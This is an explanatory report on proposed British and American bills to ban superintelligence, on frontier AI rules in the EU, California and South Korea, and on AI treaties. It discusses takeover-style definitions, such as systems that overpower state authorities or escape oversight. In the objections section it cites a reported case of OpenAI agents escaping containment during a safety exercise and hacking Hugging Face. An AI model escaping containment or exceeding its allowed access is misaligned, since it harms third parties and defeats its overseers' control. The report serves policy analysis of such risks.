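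## Bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States

California's SB 53 lets each developer decide which abilities make a model too dangerous, but legislators who want to ban a kind of AI have to decide this themselves, before anyone has built it. Two bills introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence, which usually means a theoretical AI that far surpasses human reasoning. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September.

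### What the British bill bans

ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, drafted the British bill. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped. The definition in the introduced bill, as quoted in the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches the one in ControlAI's published draft almost word for word, though other clauses may have changed.

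ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a system that did better science than any person would not qualify unless it could also damage national security in this way.

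The wording leaves some doubt about how powerful the system must be. The four authorities are joined by "and", so a court would have to decide whether the system must be able to overcome all of them or just one. "Circumvent" is also much weaker than "neutralise". A program that could shut down power stations and evade the police might meet a loose reading of the definition without being especially intelligent. Whether a model meets the definition could also depend on its setting, since it can do less damage on an isolated computer than with internet access and a bank account.

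Sobel and the campaign had earlier backed an amendment with a different definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system must have all three abilities to meet this definition, while the later bill's definition has no international element.

The bill also regulates "precursors", the inputs, abilities and research that could lead to superintelligence:

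- Precursor resources are measurable inputs. The Home Secretary must list computing power and can add others. Designated suppliers must record who their customers are, how much they use and, if known, for what purpose.
- Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The bill names four: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The system must have the ability "independently", but it still counts as independent if a person merely carries out its instructions.
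- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only one named is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training other AI systems.

The bill provides for monitoring resources but sets no limit on training computation. The Home Secretary must write regulations on precautions relating to AI systems' skills, which must cover filtering the training data and not rewarding dangerous behaviour during training. Before making these regulations, the Home Secretary must explain to Parliament which dangers they address and why they go no further than necessary. The bill bans automated AI research outright.

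### Offences and enforcement in Britain

A person commits an offence by intentionally developing superintelligence or helping to develop it, or by recklessly disregarding the risk of doing so. Good intentions and compliance with a voluntary code are not defences to the intentional charge. The maximum sentence is life in prison. A company can be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must normally order the destruction of the models and equipment involved. Automated AI research carries the same penalties.

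The offence of helping to develop superintelligence covers any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, and it sets no minimum level of ability. A small firm might train a weak model to test its clients' security by breaking into their networks. The clients have agreed to this, but the model could also break into the networks of people who haven't. Under the bill's wording, the firm's engineers could face life sentences even though their model poses no threat to any government. The bill defines a "material" improvement as one that an expert would consider meaningful, but this definition applies only to the section on precautions, not to this offence.

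Anyone who takes part in a company's offence, including an employee, is also treated as having committed it, unless they can show that they didn't intend to take part, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A judge must consider the person's role when sentencing them.

The regulator is the Home Secretary, who may delegate enforcement to a public authority. Inspectors can test a model themselves and forbid the developer from watching or keeping the detailed results, which makes it harder for the developer to train its next model to pass the tests. The Home Secretary can suspend work that seems likely to break the law. An emergency direction can stop work for six months at a time, even if the developer has broken no rule. The bill contains no appeal procedure, so a company would presumably have to ask a court for judicial review.

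The penalty for ignoring the required precautions mistakenly refers to section 13(7), on how often ministers review their own assessment, instead of section 13(9), which creates the offence. The Act could also take effect before the rules that protect whistleblowers and people who report their own accidents are ready, because it would start three months after royal assent but ministers would have six months to write those rules.

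The ban does not apply to work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, where most frontier developers train their models. The bill therefore requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, though not to secure one. Others have already drafted a treaty on this subject. The bill also requires a ministerial meeting at least twice a year and an annual report to Parliament. Giving this job to the Home Secretary is odd because other ministers normally lead on treaties.

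### The American bill

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

On 3 September, sponsors Sanders and Casar published a summary of a broader version, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading chatbots arguably fitted that description already. The introduced version covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains. It also drops the words on easy modification, so a developer might stay within the law by stopping one short round of fine-tuning before the limit.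 Some press coverage still describes the older text. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, for instance, gives 3 September as the date of introduction, but a press release from Sanders's Senate office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming".

The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure the EU uses for systemic risk. According to Stan, the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. That description includes no end date. A president or Congress that disliked the department could leave it short of staff, but this would prolong the pause, perhaps the opposite of what they would want.

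After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would submit plans before starting work and need approval before public deployment, much as under the Center for AI Policy's licensing bill. The Casar-Sanders bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

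The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies, would face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly breaking the law. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares these sentences with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

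| Subject | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Can seriously damage national security by overcoming the state's authorities | Exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Training computation | No limit, but suppliers keep records | Pause at 10²⁵ operations |
| Precursors | Precautions for four skills, ban on automated AI research | Ban on systems with certain characteristics |
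| Authority | Home Secretary | New cabinet-level department |
| Approval before deployment | No | Yes |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Main penalty for companies | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover | Dissolution |
| International ban | Government must seek one | Government must seek one |

### One training project under both bills

Imagine a company that wants to train a model to write software and design medicines, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its existing AI agents propose the training methods, and an engineer approves each stage in advance. Halfway through training, the company tests the new model on 50 practice networks, and it breaks into 21 without help, compared with 8 for the previous model. It also beats experienced people on 90 of 200 professional tasks and equals them on another 40, but nobody knows whether it could defeat a government.

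If the project is in London, the company can start, but it must take the required precautions. This is difficult because writing software and breaking into it use many of the same techniques. Under the bill, developers are expected to manage such overlaps, and strict regulations could make it hard to train any good programming model.

The rise from 8 networks to 21 in the test is surely a material improvement, so the law now presumes there was a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must still show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or carried on when a reasonable developer would have stopped. The managers would be wise to pause, but the bill doesn't specify when they may resume, and further training on software will probably make the model better at breaking in.

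The company's use of AI agents is probably lawful, because the ban on automated AI research does not apply if a person approves the methods before each important stage. This could be a loophole, since the project might be legal even if an engineer approved every proposal without reading it. The bill disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills, but it has no such rule for automated research.

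In Boston, the company couldn't begin, because 3 × 10²⁵ is above the American limit. Once the pause ended, it would need a charter and an approved plan. The department would also have to decide whether the model was superintelligent. The model beats people on 90 of the 200 tasks (45%), so it does not exceed them in most. But it could pass half with a different set of tasks, or if it were compared with ordinary adults instead of experienced professionals, and the sponsors' press release does not specify which people or domains to use. Under the definition of 3 September, the model would probably already be illegal, since it matches or exceeds people on 130 tasks (65%).

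Some of the chemistry that helps a model design a drug could also help it design a poison, so the department might find a banned precursor characteristic in a model that the company built for hospitals.

### When must a developer stop?

People should be able to know in advance what a criminal law forbids. The ban on chemical weapons meets this standard even though its definition depends on purpose, because a chemist generally knows what she is making and why. An AI developer can't be as sure, because a model may acquire abilities during training that nobody planned, and the developer discovers them by testing a model that already exists. If the only offence were to create a system capable of overpowering the state, an honest developer would have no clear point at which to stop, and a prosecutor might be unable to prove the offence until the system had overpowered the state.

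A threshold based on computation is much clearer. A developer can calculate how much computation a model will need before training starts, and the company that supplies the chips has its own records. But the American pause would stop a harmless model trained with 10²⁵ operations and allow a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10²⁴.

An offence that depends on capability tests can give developers a reason not to test. Under the British bill, a court judging recklessness considers what a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have done, and whether the developer ignored test results. A company that never tested whether its model could hack would leave less evidence against itself. The Home Secretary could fix this by making tests compulsory. The bill allows regulations to specify evaluation methods but does not expressly require developers to use them.

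An official order to stop is clearer than any definition, because the company knows exactly what it must stop doing and when. Under the British bill, disobeying such an order carries at most two years in prison, while the much vaguer offence of helping to develop superintelligence carries life. A developer that continued after an order might be guilty of both offences. Even so, it would be fairer to attach the longest sentences to defying an order or concealing dangerous results, and to use computation and capability tests mainly to decide whom officials should inspect.

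### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that a country that stops alone will fall behind. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that the United States could do the same with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

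The comparison supports negotiation better than it supports the bill, because Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to limits on both sides, whereas the bill would stop American developers before China had agreed to anything. Supporters can answer that a country would gain little by being the first to build a superintelligence nobody can control. That argument holds if Sobel was right when he told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how" to control one. If a developer found a reliable method of control, the British ban would still apply, because its definition depends on what a system can do and not on whether it can be controlled.

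Other critics accept the danger but want a milder law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach". Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. He also argues that no other industry gets to set safety rules by its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary commitments, but it doesn't show that a ban is better than compulsory audits or permits.

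Sanders also cites recent accidents. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is strong evidence for regulating hacking ability and securing test environments, but weaker evidence for a separate ban on superintelligence, because the models involved would probably not have met either bill's main definition.

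Some people at the AI companies want the ban. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be gambling on it.

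### Prospects, and versions for other countries

Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, meaning a legislator proposed it without government backing, and Pinsent Masons says such bills very rarely pass. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often use such bills to draw attention to an issue. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security.

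The government has been cautious for some time. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that existing rules already regulated AI. A month later, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised ministers for not introducing a promised bill on advanced AI, and called for one that would make pursuing superintelligence illegal. Sobel belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but a member could support such regulation and still vote against life sentences.

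The American bill is in committee, according to Tom's Guide. The Los Angeles Times says it is unlikely to pass, since Republicans control Congress and legislators have struggled to agree on much milder rules. Trump also opposes sweeping federal oversight.

ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but there is no sign that it has published a bill for any of them. Adapting the British text would take more than changing the names, because it defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the authorities of one country. If Iceland adopted that definition, a system might count as superintelligent there but not in Britain, because Iceland has no army and a much smaller police force. States that wanted to ban the same systems would need a definition that did not depend on their own strength.

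## How consistent frontier AI rules are across jurisdictions

Governments that make rules on advanced AI tend to cover the same subjects, such as testing and incident reports, but some use statutes and others use voluntary guidelines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, working paper, August 2026) has the most detailed measurements of these differences. It covers rules on general-purpose AI as a whole, not just frontier models.

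### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, from France, Japan and the United Kingdom to Kenya, Peru and Taiwan. By the researchers' test, none is home to a company that has trained a model above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere build general-purpose models, but outside estimates put them below that threshold. The United Kingdom's inclusion is debatable because Google DeepMind is based in London, although its parent company is American. The researchers chose the twenty partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole.

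Schwab and colleagues searched for four kinds of rule. The first covers systemic risk assessment, which examines dangers that could disrupt a whole sector or cause a disaster. The second covers evaluation and verification, meaning tests of what a model does and checks on what its developer claims. The third covers prohibitions and any monitoring for breaches. The fourth requires reporting of serious incidents, such as a death or a major failure of infrastructure.

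Legal surveys often don't show whether a country has no rule or nobody searched properly. In this study, researchers recorded an absence only after they had searched official gazettes, statute databases and government websites with a fixed set of terms, and an outside expert had read the results without identifying a missing text. They recorded 205 absences, alongside 382 provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. South Africa had no provisions in any of the four areas, and its government had withdrawn the only text that might have counted, a draft AI policy, in April.

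The jurisdictions are fairly consistent in the subjects they cover but not in the legal force of their rules. Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of the four areas. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil together have 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

Evaluation has the weakest legal backing relative to the number of provisions on it. The researchers found 136, but only six are binding. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and most specify a kind of test but not a passing result. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Incident reporting has just 27 provisions, and only three include both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two of those are EU law, and the third covers AI in Brazil's courts.

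Counting documents can be a misleading way to compare countries. The United Kingdom has 16 relevant texts, more than any other country in the sample, with 44 provisions between them. Twelve of the provisions are binding, all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Japan has no binding law on the subject, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study measures what the texts require, so it can't show which country's developers behave more carefully.

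Some of the paper's figures need checking. Its conclusion says that fifteen jurisdictions, not sixteen, have rules in three areas. Taiwan may account for the difference, because the results table lists it as having evaluation rules while the text says it has none. The abstract also says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the results list Article 30 of South Korea's AI act as a binding provision that applies to developers. Even if Korea counts, only two of the twenty jurisdictions impose such a duty. The EU's high score also reflects the method, because the researchers based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act.

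### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. As PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. A model trained with that much compute that only transcribes speech does not qualify, because its range of tasks is too narrow. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy.

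The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it gives the provider four more duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. It has two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or the provider expects it to. A provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

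These duties began in August 2025. According to EUbusiness, the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. There has been little time to see how the Commission will use its powers.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out an evaluation or a risk assessment. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign. Signatories agree to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find suitable experts. CSIS reports that companies complained this went beyond the Act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that developers should not "grade their own homework".

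The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, which the Act requires "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Signing the Code has limited legal effect. A provider can use it as evidence of compliance, but only an official European technical standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. Schwab and colleagues found no such standard for general-purpose models. The EU has also abolished the Commission's power to give a code general validity. A company that refuses to sign therefore has the same duties under the Act but can propose its own way of meeting them.

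### Agreement on procedure, disagreement on scope

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the commitments that 20 AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Anthropic's 2025 proposal. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess the risks of their models and take measures to reduce them. Most also include incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

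The frameworks agree much less on what those procedures are for. The table compares the three enacted state laws, which are nearly identical on these points, with the EU's rules.

| Subject | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes with little human control, loss of control | Also large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights |
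| Harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Death or serious harm to one person, and serious harm to infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |

A developer could write a safety framework that satisfies California but omits risks the EU's Code expects it to assess, such as manipulation of voters. The row on harms slightly exaggerates the difference because it follows CSIS in comparing the American definition of catastrophic risk with the EU's definition of a serious incident. SB 53 also requires developers to report some smaller accidents, such as when a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured.

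The nine frameworks' agreement on procedure is also less impressive than it looks. New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California, so the three laws mostly reflect one decision. CSIS also chose only texts about frontier AI, which leaves out any country that decided not to write one. Schwab and colleagues started from a list of jurisdictions instead, and found almost no binding duties on developers outside the EU and South Korea.

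### Two developers under three laws

Suppose a company called Alder trains a chatbot model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and earns $300 million a year. A larger company, Birch, trains one with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earns $2 billion. Both release their models in the EU, California and South Korea.

In the EU, both companies must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties, because the presumption depends on computation, not revenue. Alder could argue that its model is an exception but would need good evidence.

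California's SB 53 does not apply to Alder, whose model used only half the compute needed to reach the law's threshold. Birch exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds, so all of the law's duties apply to it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Most of the Act concerns labels for AI-generated content and AI in sensitive fields such as energy and finance. It also covers "high-performance" AI, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says begins at 10²⁶ FLOP. Operators of these systems may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and protect users. The law firm Baker Botts says that, under a draft notice, they must also submit the results.

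Schwab and colleagues explain that to fall within the Korean category, a model must cross the threshold, be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its risks are. Alder falls outside the category at once. Birch can't tell from its training records alone whether its model is covered, because the other two conditions require judging how the model compares with others and how much harm it could do.

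| | Alder: 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $300 million | Birch: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | All duties for systemic risk | All duties for systemic risk |
| California | No duties under SB 53 | All duties of a large frontier developer |
| South Korea | Not high-performance AI | High-performance AI if it meets two further conditions |

Revenue affects different duties in California and Korea. If Alder's next model used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the company's revenue stayed the same, California would require a short report on release and reports of any critical incidents, but no safety framework. In Korea, revenue helps decide whether a foreign company needs a local representative. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) lists three alternative tests: 1 trillion won ($681 million) in worldwide revenue, 10 billion won in Korean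 sales, or a million daily users in the country. Birch needs a representative because of its worldwide revenue. Alder might need one too if its chatbot is popular in Korea, even though it has no frontier duties there.

Suppose a hospital relies on one of these models, which recommends the wrong dose, and a patient dies. If this happens in the EU, either company would have to report it, within ten days if it has signed the Code. In California, Birch would probably have no duty to report, because one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk and nobody lost control of the model. Korea's act and decree contain no duty to report serious incidents, though in the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a notice that might partly fill this gap.

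The penalties also differ greatly. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports a maximum Korean fine of 30 million won, about $20,300, and only for a company that has ignored an order to correct a violation. For Birch that is 0.001% of a year's revenue. The Korean government also promised at least a year without investigations or sanctions. California can seek up to $1 million per violation.

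### How many models are above each threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, and two with more than 10²⁶. CSIS cites figures for May 2026 from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training computation, showing around fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above 10²⁶: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5.

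That makes about 18 models above the EU's threshold, fewer than Kumar and Manning reported a year earlier. A model's total training compute can't fall, so the two counts must use different criteria. CSIS says its figures cover notable models currently on the market, so they may exclude some older ones.

In January 2026, the Korean government said that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met its test for high-performance AI. The two extra conditions could explain this, but Asia Business Daily had reported in September 2025 that no model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. By then, public estimates already listed at least two models that had. Officials may have wanted confirmation from developers before counting a model.

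Counts for the newest models are particularly uncertain. CSIS names three models, all from 2025. Its list omits Anthropic's Mythos, although the same report describes how Mythos's skill at finding software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Mythos is probably missing because outsiders don't know its total training compute, not because it is small. Developers of closed models seldom publish that figure, and researchers estimate it from clues such as the hardware and the length of training, so the public counts are best read as minimums.

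Regulators can ask the companies instead. The EU's rules require providers to identify themselves to regulators, and 김 (2026) reported in November, in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, that New York had begun registering the companies its law covers. The state will learn which developers are above its thresholds, though not necessarily how many models they have.

Kumar and Manning also forecast a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP (90% range 45 to 148). They assumed that the computation used for AI would increase about fourfold each year, and that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

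Not all of those models would be regulated. The EU's rules don't apply to a model that is available only in China, for example, and may not cover a video generator. But companies that modify someone else's model could acquire duties of their own, which would raise the number of regulated models. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* objects that Korea's threshold ensures very few models will ever qualify, but if dozens of models pass 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028, as forecast, only the two extra conditions can keep the Korean list short.

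A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest model. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady. But to tell whether the law applied to it, Alder would need to know how much computation its biggest rival had used, and the rival would probably keep that secret.

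### Why the rules resemble each other

One common explanation is the "Brussels effect", legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's ability to export its standards. Other legislatures may copy EU law, or companies may follow it everywhere because a single standard is cheaper.

There is some evidence that legislatures copy from other jurisdictions. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the Chilean government's substitute text for its AI bill closely follows the EU's AI Act, though the bill has stalled. Korea's drafters also referred to the AI Act, among other international sources, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. But the copying has mainly been of the EU's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside Korea that had adopted the Act's separate category for general-purpose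 models. The CIS model law likewise borrows the risk groups but has no special rules for the largest models.

The effect on companies is harder to judge. Schwab and colleagues review the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. The opposing argument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a different version for each market would be expensive. Each argument can be right for different duties. If Alder tests its model and secures the weights to satisfy the EU, Californians benefit too, but California's officials don't get the incident reports.

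CSIS prefers the explanation that the same people and companies helped write many of the rules. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the California report, was also vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. Bengio supported California's SB 1047 before he began work on the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on most of the texts, and many campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic.

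This explains the common procedures well, because companies were already using safety frameworks before these became law. It explains less about the definitions, which differ between Brussels and Sacramento even though the same experts and companies were involved in both. CSIS shows that people could have carried ideas from one text to another, but it doesn't trace particular clauses. It also acknowledges that the Global South was absent from these discussions. Yet Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the strictest duties in the Schwab sample, so their drafters must have had other sources.

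CSIS has a reason to play down European influence, because it wants the federal government to build on the state laws and not regard them as imported EU rules. Its chronology is still persuasive. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP while the EU was still negotiating its own rules for these models, and the EU negotiators used the American figure as a benchmark.

Apart from the shared wording of the American state laws, the best evidence of direct copying is the threshold in Biden's order, which three states and Korea now use. Asia Business Daily reported that Korea's figure followed an American national security memorandum, not the EU's lower threshold. Korea's rule still differs from California's because it adds two conditions.

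Existing institutions explain many of the differences. Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies in the Schwab study existed before they began working on AI, and they tend to regulate whoever they regulated before. Korea's financial supervisor, for example, asks banks to report AI incidents immediately, but its guidelines are voluntary and don't cover the model's developer. In India, a six-hour reporting rule written for cybersecurity covers some AI-related attacks. A government that copied either rule without the institution behind it would get much less from it.

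### When differences help and when they leave gaps

Different rules are useful experiments if somebody can compare the results and a mistake does limited damage. Deadlines for reporting incidents are a good candidate for such an experiment. Birch would have to report some accidents much sooner in New York than in California. After a few years, officials could check whether the early reports helped other companies avoid the same fault, or whether they were so incomplete that the later reports were more useful. This comparison would be fairer than most comparisons between countries because the same companies report under both laws.

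Korea may be a less informative experiment. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) argues that a country that legislates first can't learn from the mistakes of others, and cites a survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups had no system for complying. That burden is real, but it comes from the rules on labels and sensitive uses, since hardly any start-up trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Other countries could learn from Korea's experience, but they will learn little about frontier safety while the government imposes no sanctions and believes that no model falls under the frontier rules.

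No rule in the Schwab study's sample creates a body to combine incident reports from different companies and countries. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though France and Germany get one from EU law. Where a duty exists, each report goes to a separate authority. If a fault in Birch's model contributed to one death in each of twelve countries, each government could treat the death there as an isolated accident.

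A second gap is between finding a danger and acting on it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models that companies choose to submit, but it can't order a developer to change one. Schwab and colleagues point out that closing this gap requires a new legal mandate, not better science, and that a country can create one without waiting for an international agreement. Britain would find the mandate harder to enforce than to create, since a developer based in California might delay its British release.

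Smaller countries can also rely on another authority's powers. One proposal in the study is that they record incidents under the harm categories in the EU's Code and share the records with the AI Office, which can demand information from a provider or require it to withdraw a model. Kenya, for instance, could then report a fault to an authority able to act on it. The weakness is that the AI Office would decide which reports deserved attention, and its staff are already short of resources.

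Countries that are still drafting laws can easily avoid some of these gaps. Australia is preparing a law that would require risk assessments and incident reports, according to 김. It could set its own compute threshold and penalties but use the Code's harm categories and deadlines, so that a developer could send the same report to Australia and the EU.

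## AI treaties and the national laws they require

A country that borrows another's legal definitions and deadlines can drop them at any time. A treaty removes some of that freedom, because it obliges each party to the others to have laws that carry out what they agreed. Governments have concluded one treaty on AI so far, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is not yet in force. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, have drafted a much stricter agreement to prevent superintelligence.

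### What the Council of Europe convention asks for

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It adopted the AI convention on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The negotiations took about two years. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) lists the EU, companies, civil society and observer states from outside Europe among the participants. Countries outside Europe can join the convention.

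Parties must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can do this through "legislative, administrative or other measures", so a state whose existing laws and ministry rules already do the job may not need a new act. The measures have to cover several subjects:

- People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to learn enough to challenge its decisions, and to complain to an authority.
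- Whoever develops or uses AI must identify, assess and reduce the risks to human rights and democracy, and keep records.
- The government must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.
- At least one independent body must oversee compliance.
- The government must report to the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing forum, within two years of joining.

The convention contains no compute threshold, no deadline for incident reports and no required penalty, so a drafter implementing it would have to answer nearly all the questions that the drafter of a national model law faces. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, specifies what each member must make a crime.

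Parties have the most freedom in how they regulate private companies. They must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address" the risks by either applying the convention's principles and obligations or taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do the same for companies that market or use AI in the EU, but through its existing AI Act. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures but doesn't specify which.

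Suppose a private bank rejects a loan on the advice of an AI system. In Norway, the customer could expect the government to apply the convention's rules on information and complaints to the bank, but in Ukraine she couldn't tell from the declaration what the bank must do for her. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. Every party has to do something about private companies, so "exemption" is a little too strong, but a party that chooses other measures decides largely for itself how much to do. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's handling of public authorities and private companies to the setting in which governments negotiated it.

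A party also need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model would therefore usually be outside the convention during training, which is when California's legislators and MIRI's researchers both want some control over it.

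### HUDERIA

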